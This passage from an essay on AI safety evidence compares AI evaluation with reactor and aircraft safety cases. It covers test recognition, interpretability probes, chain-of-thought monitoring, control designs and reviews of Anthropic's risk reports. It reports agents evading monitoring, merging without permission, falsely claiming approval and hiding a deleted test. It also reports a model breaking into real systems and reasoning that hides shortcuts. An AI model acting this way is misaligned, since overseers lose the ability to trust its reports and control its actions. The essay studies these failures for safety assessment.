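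$$p < \frac{3}{(1-q)\,n}.$$

With 3,000 clean tests, the limit is 1 in 1,000 if the model recognises none of them and 1 in 100 if it recognises 90 per cent. If it recognises all of them, the tests set no limit. The formula has the same form as the one for failures that nobody notices. But testers can measure how many failures a monitor misses by planting known cases, whereas $q$ is hard to measure because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

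### More realistic tests and real use

Developers can start by making tests look more like real use. They can build them from recorded conversations with users, which contain realistic spelling mistakes, half-finished requests and changes of subject. This works well for testing ordinary behaviour, but it helps less with the situations that safety testers fear most, such as an agent finding a chance to copy its own weights to an outside computer, because no recordings of those exist. Testers have to invent these situations, and the system may recognise that they are invented.

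Testing an agent requires a whole working environment. Imitation websites and databases rarely have the clutter of real ones, but connecting a test to the live internet lets the agent do real damage. Anthropic suspended such connections in October because of what its models had done on real websites.

A developer can check how realistic its test prompts are by training a classifier to tell them apart from real ones. If the classifier does much better than chance, the test prompts contain a clue that the model being tested could also use. A result near chance is less conclusive, because a larger model may find a clue that the classifier missed.

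Realistic tests would also help with the opposite mistake, in which a model treats real use as a test. When Claude broke into other organisations' systems during the cybersecurity tests described earlier, its instructions said it was in a simulation. An agent that has learned that tempting situations are usually staged may act carelessly in a real one.

Observation in real use corresponds to the road test. It avoids staging and is the best evidence available for failures that happen often. The West Virginia team needed only three cars because the Volkswagens emitted too much on nearly every journey. If a model misbehaves in one conversation in a million, developers would need to monitor about three million conversations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it once, even with a monitor that missed nothing. People are already using the model during this monitoring. Developers can reduce the harm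 by starting with their own staff or a small group of customers, but a model that distinguishes a small trial from a full release could still behave differently in the two.

### Sensors inside the network

Before engineers load a wing until it breaks, they cover it with strain gauges, small strips of metal foil whose electrical resistance changes as they stretch. Without the gauges, the A380 test would have shown only that the wing failed slightly below its target. The readings let engineers compare the stretching at each point with their calculations, see where the calculations were wrong and work out how to strengthen the wing.

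Interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, may help safety testers find out why a model refuses to help with a crime. Its internal activity may help to show whether it responded to the danger or to signs of a test. The model would refuse in the laboratory in either case, but if it was responding to signs of a test, it might help with the crime in actual use.

The network is easier to instrument than the wing in one respect, because testers can record every activation, but the readings are harder to interpret. A manufacturer can calibrate a strain gauge by stretching it a known amount, and it will measure the same thing on any wing. Nobody has an independent measurement of test recognition to calibrate a probe against, so researchers have to fit the probe to prompts they have labelled themselves. On other kinds of prompt, it may respond to something other than test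 recognition.

Testers can also steer a model towards "real use" and repeat the safety test, much as an engineer might have disabled Volkswagen's test detection and run the car on rollers again. Researchers have tried this on a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a known fault. As a harmless imitation of a defeat device, this one wrote Python code with type hints, which are notes on what kind of data each variable holds, during tests but not in real use. Steering towards real use reduced the hints, so the method can expose a difference that ordinary testing would miss. But steering alters the network. If the steered model misbehaves, the cause may be the loss of test recognition or general damage from the steering, so researchers need to compare the result with steering of the same size in random directions.

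Probes can detect only what somebody thought to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool from Anthropic without that restriction. It uses two language models, both starting as copies of the one under study. The first receives a set of activations and describes them in ordinary words. The second tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, so the description has to contain as much of the information in the activations as possible.

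The researchers used the tool before the release of Claude Opus 4.6. Some descriptions indicated that the model was treating a situation as a test although it had not written this, and other methods supported this reading. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction, not true descriptions. A description could be partly wrong, or could carry information in odd choices of wording, and still produce a good reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions became more informative as training went on, which is encouraging but much weaker evidence than a calibration would provide.

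On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change of priorities (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team had mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them down into components and describing how these interact, but this has proved difficult. It now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially finding misaligned reasoning that a model does not write down and tracing the causes of bad behaviour. The team has had more success turning a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools on models in use. The team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

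Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar turn a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Cammarata is less pessimistic about full understanding. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread early evidence as showing that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same units. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, he estimates that about 90 per cent of the units' roles have one main job and only 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. These figures depend on what counts as one job. Even if they are right, knowing what each unit responds to is not enough to predict what billions of weights will do together on a new prompt.

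Internal measurements can also lose their value as evidence if developers train on them. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) describes experiments that penalised models whenever an internal detector found signs of deception. Some models learned to avoid the detector without becoming honest. A developer who wants to use a detector as evidence should therefore keep it out of training.

### Written reasoning as evidence

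Most leading models write out a chain of thought, the working that leads to an answer or an action. In tests, this text often reveals why a model did something. It may contain a plan to tamper with a scoring program, or a remark that the situation looks staged. On a long problem, the text is also part of the process that produces the answer, because the model can do only a fixed number of steps of computation for each token it writes and needs the text as working memory.

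*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies and other organisations, recommended monitoring a model's written reasoning but warned that the value of doing so might be fragile. Google's account of a training accident, published on 13 October 2026, shows one way that value can be lost. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the accident to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

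In a small training run that did not contribute to any released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts mistakenly covered the written reasoning as well as the answers. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the measurements from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while features typical of shortcuts became 26 per cent more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent at the end. In a similar run in which the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start.

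An auditor who counted suspicious words would have concluded that the training had removed more than half the problem. Suppose the model initially takes shortcuts in 100 tasks out of 1,000 and never mentions one in an honest solution. About 11 of the shortcuts go unmentioned, so a task with clean reasoning has a 1.2 per cent chance (11 in 911) of involving a shortcut. If the number of shortcuts then rises by 26 per cent to 126, and 36.4 per cent of those go unmentioned, the chance rises about fourfold to 5 per cent (46 in 920), although the clean reasoning looks the same.

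On these assumptions, the number of openly mentioned shortcuts falls only from 89 to 80, or about 10 per cent, far less than 61 per cent. Part of the 61 per cent probably reflects a change of vocabulary, because a model can still mention a shortcut while using fewer of the words that researchers were counting.

The result suggests that a model's written reasoning is better evidence of misconduct than of safety. If a model writes that it will falsify a test result and then does so, investigators have good evidence of what happened, but how much it means when a model writes nothing suspicious depends on how the developer trained it. Anyone who relies on clean reasoning to argue that a model is safe should therefore state whether training ever penalised or rewarded the reasoning, even by mistake, and how often the reasoning omits things that testers know the model did. Google could measure these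 omissions because it could recognise shortcuts from the solutions themselves, but testers looking for a hidden motive may have no solution to check.

Written reasoning may also become less useful as evidence without any accident. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how well models could solve problems without writing out the steps and how well they could control what the written steps look like. Both abilities make the reasoning less useful. Models with lower pretraining loss were better at the first, and reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase the second. The researchers call both imperfect proxies, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they improve. If so, the steep fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss during 2026 has weakened this kind of safety evidence.

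Recent models fit this expectation. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less informative to monitors than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the institute's own pre-release tests. The trend is not uniform. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older model, still has more control over its written reasoning than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for such control did not yet exist.

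Mickens (2026), in *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security*, argues that the weakness is permanent. A network computes with numbers and translates them into language only at the end, so its written reasoning, and any text that a tool extracts from its activations, may misrepresent the computation. He recommends adding protections that do not depend on reading the model. One is taint tracking, in which the surrounding software labels everything the model produces, follows it through the computer and stops it from affecting specified files or settings. If an agent's output can never reach the controls of a power station, the people deploying it do not have to decide whether its reasoning was honest, but they do have to list the right controls beforehand and make sure that the tracking software has no gaps.

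## How evidence is combined into a safety case

Each kind of evidence covers only part of a system's behaviour, so somebody has to judge whether the combined evidence justifies running it. In British nuclear licensing, the operator makes that judgement first and defends it in writing to the regulator. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to that industry in 1965. The regulator sets a goal, and the operator chooses how to meet it. The goal is usually to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the operator may stop adding protection only when the cost of the next measure would be grossly out of proportion to its benefit.

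Accidents led other industries to adopt the method. In July 1988, gas exploded on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and 167 people died. The night shift had started a pump without knowing that its safety valve had been removed for maintenance. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that every offshore operator submit a safety case, and regulations made this compulsory in 1992. British railways followed in 1994. Feakins and colleagues mention later use in healthcare and high-rise buildings. They also cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that connects each goal to the evidence for it.

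### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that fuel had probably escaped during the refuelling and touched a pipe carrying very hot air near one of the tanks.

The fleet already had a safety case meant to find such dangers. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had compiled it between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". When BAE Systems handed over its part in 2004, it had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified.

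Haddon-Cave found that almost everyone involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Engineers who already trust an aircraft tend to rate an unexamined hazard as improbable, and a long list of such ratings then seems to confirm their trust. The flying record was also weaker evidence than it looked, because the Royal Air Force had added air-to-air refuelling only in 1982, during the Falklands War, and earlier flights had not tested it.

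Haddon-Cave wanted shorter cases in plain language. The organisation responsible for an aircraft would write them itself, with help from the people who fly and repair it, and keep them up to date. He also proposed calling them "risk cases", so that the writers would look for dangers. According to Feakins and colleagues, the ministry considered risk cases and rejected them. It set up an independent aviation safety regulator in 2010, however. The engineer Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that the writers should try to show that the system is unsafe, because people who look for support for a conclusion usually find some. One way to follow her advice is to write, next to each piece of evidence, an observation that would defeat it.

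### A pipe break and a coding agent

Here are two small cases built this way. In the first, a reactor operator claims that the fuel stays below its temperature limit of 1,204 °C after a large pipe break. In the second, a company claims that an AI agent takes no unauthorised action while it works on the company's website code. The agent may edit its own copy of the code but may not contact outside computers, and only a person may approve a change to the live version.

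Testing cannot show that the agent will never do something unauthorised, so the company has to claim a maximum rate instead, such as fewer than 1 session in 10,000. The reactor claim is also quantitative, based on the 95/95 standard for simulated accidents.

| Case | Evidence | Assumption that links it to the claim | Observation that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor | 59 simulated accidents, all below the limit | The ranges for the inputs include the plant's true values | A measurement at the plant that falls outside its range |
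| Reactor | Comparison with pipe-break tests on several rigs | The program's errors are no larger in a full-size plant | A full-size test with a flow pattern that the program does not predict |
| Reactor | Laboratory tests of heated cladding, which set the limit | Cladding in the plant is as tough as the samples | Used cladding that breaks under conditions the limit allows |
| Agent | 30,000 trial sessions with no unauthorised action | The trials resemble the real work, and the agent treats them the same way | Frequent violations in real use, or behaviour that changes when the agent recognises a trial |
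| Agent | A monitor that caught all 59 planted violations | Real violations look like the planted ones | A violation that people discover and the monitor missed |
| Agent | Permissions that prevent the agent from changing the live website | The agent has no other way to change it | A forgotten password or account that gives the agent access |

Regulators have seen observations of this kind for reactors. In 2009 the NRC warned that some older programs did not account for uranium fuel conducting heat less well as it ages, and in 2011 it warned that this omission could affect the temperatures calculated for pipe breaks. Laboratory tests in the 2000s also showed that cladding absorbs hydrogen in service and then needs less oxidation to become brittle. The hydrogen finding challenges the existing limits themselves, because fuel could meet them and still break.

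The closest field evidence for the agent is *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), which covers 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Severe cases of evading monitoring occurred in about 2 per cent of sessions, and severe cases of misrepresenting success also occurred in about 2 per cent, though the two groups may overlap. Some agents merged changes into the main version of the code without permission or falsely said that a reviewing agent had approved them. One said it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted a test it could not convert.

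A rate of 2 per cent is 200 times the company's limit of 1 in 10,000. Zhang's result does not refute the claim, because the company's agent and permissions may be better than those in Zhang's sample, and not every evasion is an unauthorised action. But the company has to explain why its agent should do so much better.

A more alarming result may be less relevant to an agent that edits a website without internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, and the safeguards against hacking were off. Still, after this result, a safety case cannot assume that this model will stay within the scope of a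 task when it has the means to leave it.

The two cases also differ in how easily a mistake can be corrected. Reactor engineers can often calculate its effect. If a better model of old fuel raises the temperature in the hottest run from 1,080 °C to 1,140 °C, the claim still holds, but with a smaller margin. When an agent does something unexpected, nobody can calculate a similar correction, because one surprising action is little evidence of how many others the tests have missed.

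### Two checks that can fail together

Suppose the company's assessors begin by thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that the agent is unsafe. They test its behaviour, and they also read its written reasoning during the tests. A safe agent always passes both checks, while an unsafe agent passes each one 10 per cent of the time. After the agent passes the first check, the probability that it is unsafe is

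$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8} = 2.4\%.$$

If the checks were independent, an unsafe agent would pass both only 1 per cent of the time, and the probability would fall to 0.25 per cent.

But both checks rely on the agent not recognising the test. Suppose that most of an unsafe agent's 10 per cent chance of passing each check comes from an 8 per cent chance that it recognises the test and then shows nothing unsafe in either its actions or its reasoning. An unsafe agent then passes both checks 8.04 per cent of the time, and the probability that the agent is unsafe falls only to 1.97 per cent. A hundred more checks that rely on the same assumption could not bring it below 1.96 per cent.

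The assessors would gain much more by investigating the assumption. If they could show that an unsafe agent has only a 1 per cent chance of recognising the test, the same two checks would reduce the probability to 0.26 per cent, almost as low as if the checks were independent.

When two reactor programs agree, their agreement is weaker evidence if developers fitted both to small rigs, because both could be wrong about a full-size reactor in the same way. This is why the tests in the full-size German vessel were valuable. In AI, the weakening of monitoring that AISI reports similarly reduces the value of all evidence that depends on a monitor.

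### Designs that leave less to predict

Engineers can also change the design so that the safety case depends on less of the system's behaviour. The containment building around a reactor is a clear example. A large pressurised-water reactor may hold 250 tonnes of water at about 310 °C. If all of it escapes into a building of 60,000 cubic metres, the designer can use conservation of energy and the properties of steam to calculate a pressure of about 4.4 bar, a little over four times atmospheric pressure. The designer must also allow for the heat that the fuel continues to produce, but does not need to know which way the water flows. The Semiscale result, in which the emergency water unexpectedly left through the break, would hardly have changed this calculation.

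About half the core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, and the containment building kept in nearly all the radioactive material. At Fukushima in 2011, the plant lost the power it needed for cooling, and three containments leaked after heat and pressure exceeded what they could withstand. Containment reduced how much engineers needed to predict, but they still had to predict how long the plant might go without cooling.

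Flight-envelope protection limits what a pilot can make an aircraft do. In normal operation, the computers of an Airbus A320 prevent the pilot from banking beyond 67 degrees or pulling more than 2.5 times the force of gravity. The designers therefore have fewer extreme manoeuvres to analyse, although gusts can still load the wings. The protection can also cause accidents if it receives false sensor readings. In October 2008 a unit on a Qantas Airbus A330 sent false readings of the angle at which air met the wings. The computers twice pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening, and more than 100 people were hurt.

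A third design pairs a complex controller with a simple one. The computer scientist Lui Sha described it in 2001 under the name Simplex. The complex controller runs the machine, and a small program switches control to the simple one while it can still bring the machine to safety.

Suppose a neural network drives a warehouse cart towards a wall at speed $v$. The switching program checks the cart every $\tau$ seconds, the network can accelerate it by at most $a$, and the brakes slow it by $b$. The program can safely leave the network in charge until the next check if the distance to the wall is at least

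$$d = v\tau + \tfrac{1}{2}a\tau^2 + \frac{(v+a\tau)^2}{2b}.$$

The first two terms are the farthest the cart can travel before the next check, and the last is its stopping distance from the highest speed it could have reached by then. At 2 metres per second, with checks every 0.1 seconds and both $a$ and $b$ equal to 1 metre per second squared, the total is 2.41 metres. The proof covers any network, even one trained to hit the wall, but it holds only if the brakes, the distance sensor and the limit on acceleration work as assumed.

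The coding agent can have a version of all three. Its containment is an isolated computer with no internet connection, and its flight envelope is its set of permissions. As a backup, a short program can stop the agent and restore the last version of the website that a person approved. The company can then claim that no unauthorised action takes effect, even if the agent attempts one. Supporting that claim requires evidence about a modest amount of ordinary software, and much less evidence about the model's billions of weights than the company would need without these safeguards.

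This works for the website because every change must pass through software the company controls, and because yesterday's version is a safe state the company can always return to. Other uses of AI lack one or both of these conditions. Nobody can recall a secret once an agent has sent it out, or make a user forget dangerous advice from a chatbot. An agent that balances a power grid cannot just stop, so it needs a second controller that can take over.

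Isolation also needs checking, as Claude's four break-ins from supposedly offline tests showed. A backup that is itself a neural network is another weakness. Since 2023, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, have studied using a weaker but more trusted language model to check the work of a stronger one. This resembles Simplex, except that nobody can verify the weaker model the way they can verify a braking rule.

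### The dispute over safety cases for AI

Joshua Clymer, Nick Gabrieli and colleagues published one of the first general proposals for AI safety cases in March 2024. They described four kinds of argument a developer can make: that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it from doing so, that it can be trusted to behave well even where it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. They expected developers to rely less on the first kind as models became stronger. Later that year, Buhl and colleagues published the account of objectives, scope, arguments and evidence outlined earlier, and acknowledged that nobody yet had a clear idea of what such cases would look like. Feakins and colleagues note that the International AI Safety Report uses both proposals to define safety cases, and that AISI made the subject a research programme in 2024.

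Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety assurance, think the AI researchers adopted the term "safety case" but left out most of the method. Both 2024 proposals justify safety cases partly by their use in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. If AI developers do not use those industries' techniques, the industries' experience is no reason to trust the developers' safety cases.

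Their main objection is that AI developers write the safety case for a finished model. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not merely because it passed its tests. Most of the AI proposals contain little about decisions during training, such as which data to leave out or whether to use an architecture that makes a model's reasoning harder to read.

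Feakins and colleagues also object to how the proposals choose hazards. Clymer and colleagues concentrate on catastrophes, which they define as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal counts as a hazard only when it could do that much harm, and who decides. They would have developers keep a log of hazards from the beginning, remove those they can and reduce the rest. For knowledge about weapons, a developer might first consider what is in the training data, then train the model to refuse harmful requests, then add another safeguard for requests that still get through. A named person would decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

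The 2024 proposals contain part of an answer. Clymer and colleagues choose to focus on release decisions, but say developers could adapt the framework to decide whether to continue training. Buhl and colleagues also briefly discuss stages before release. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge both points but find the treatment too thin.

Lee and colleagues give a stronger defence of cases that centre on the finished model. Developers cannot design out hazards that they discover only after training. Testers may also have no right answer to compare a model with, and they often have to argue that it is no worse than the people or software it replaces, which nobody formally certified. Lee and colleagues conclude that classical methods are not enough on their own. Feakins and colleagues reply to such arguments that the older lessons remain relevant despite new technology, although they concede that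 formal methods will probably struggle with large networks.

Lee and colleagues also want the case to begin at the design stage, with a risk assessment, and to change with each new test result or report from use. The two groups disagree mainly about how much of the old method still applies, and the evidence on that is mixed. A record of careful development is weaker evidence for a neural network than for an engine, because an engineer who thickens a turbine blade can calculate the new stress, while a developer who changes the training data has to test the model to find out how its behaviour changed. But tests of the finished model can mislead an assessor who doesn't know how the developer trained it. After Google's training accident, for example, only someone who knew about the mistaken penalty would have known to distrust the model's clean reasoning.

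Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, raises the more basic objection that writing a safety case is bad for a developer's thinking. He argues that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt has described what engineers call "paper safety", where the document is used only to approve a decision somebody has already made. The Nimrod case shows that this can happen in older industries too, despite their standards.

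### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports are the public documents closest to a full safety case for a leading AI model. The first was a trial in October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). It argued that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) appeared on the same day. METR had seen drafts with and without the confidential parts.

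Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had on 15 July, including Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a slightly more capable model that only Anthropic's staff use. The report rates the risk from misalignment as "low". The previous rating was "very low", as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on ai.rud.is, points out.

Anthropic calls a computation inside a model misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it, for example, unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. The report sets out eight ways in which misalignment could contribute to a catastrophe, such as a model sabotaging safety research, hiding a weakness in code for a later model to use, or copying itself to outside computers. It then divides the risk by type of misalignment:

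$$\text{risk} = \sum_i P_i \times H_i \times U_i.$$

Here $P_i$ is the probability that a type of misalignment exists, $H_i$ is the expected harm if it does, and $U_i$ is the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. The three types are misalignment that Anthropic knows about, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour across a wide range of situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular situations. Anthropic argues that, for each type, at least one of these factors is small.

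Much of this argument depends on the first of the report's eight claims, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to work against the company's checks without leaving signs. Mowshowitz describes the evidence in *Anthropic Risk Report*. In tests, the models were poor at reasoning without writing it down, keeping their plans out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and choosing when to misbehave. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

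Invented numbers show how much this dependence matters. Suppose that, if the first claim is true, widespread unknown misalignment has a 1 per cent chance of existing and safeguards would fail to stop 30 per cent of the harm. The two factors multiply to 0.3 per cent. If the claim is false, misalignment is easier to miss and harder to stop, so let the figures be 20 per cent and 95 per cent, which multiply to 19 per cent. With only a 5 per cent chance that the claim is false, the overall figure is

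$$0.95 \times 0.3\% + 0.05 \times 19\% = 1.2\%,$$

four times the first estimate. More than three-quarters of it comes from the unlikely case in which the claim is false.

Anthropic lists several ways it might be wrong. The models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, or recognise tests more often. Their abilities might change suddenly with scale, and misalignment that appears only in some situations might be more harmful and harder to find. It says it chose "low" because of this uncertainty, although its claims taken at face value would imply "very low".

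Mowshowitz agrees with the rating but finds several of the arguments weak. One is that a model would have to try many times to cause a catastrophe, so monitoring would catch at least one attempt. He replies that Anthropic did not notice the break-ins during its tests until it went back to search. He also doubts that ruling out eight pathways rules out all others, because the company chose the eight and planned for them. Its handling of those eight is weak evidence of how it would handle a danger it had not thought of. The watch lists for warheads have the same problem.

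### METR's reviews

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the misalignment argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to consider the risk of catastrophic harm low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards or the training meant to make the models behave well.

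They were much more critical of the evidence. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect it if the risk were higher. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

In the terms of the 2024 proposals, Jurkovic and colleagues accepted an argument from inability, the kind that Clymer and colleagues expected to become less useful as models improved. Their agreement therefore does little to support a similar rating for a stronger model, even one with the same safeguards and training. Relying on inability also makes it more important to measure capability, which is becoming harder. Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as less confident than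 in earlier reports because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight, and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to remove any part of the review or veto its publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

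METR has also reviewed a separate argument about the risk that AI will speed up AI research. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, which is supposed to prompt action before the risk becomes high.

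For the November review, METR had much more access, including extensive data that Anthropic has not published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see where they must rely on METR's word.
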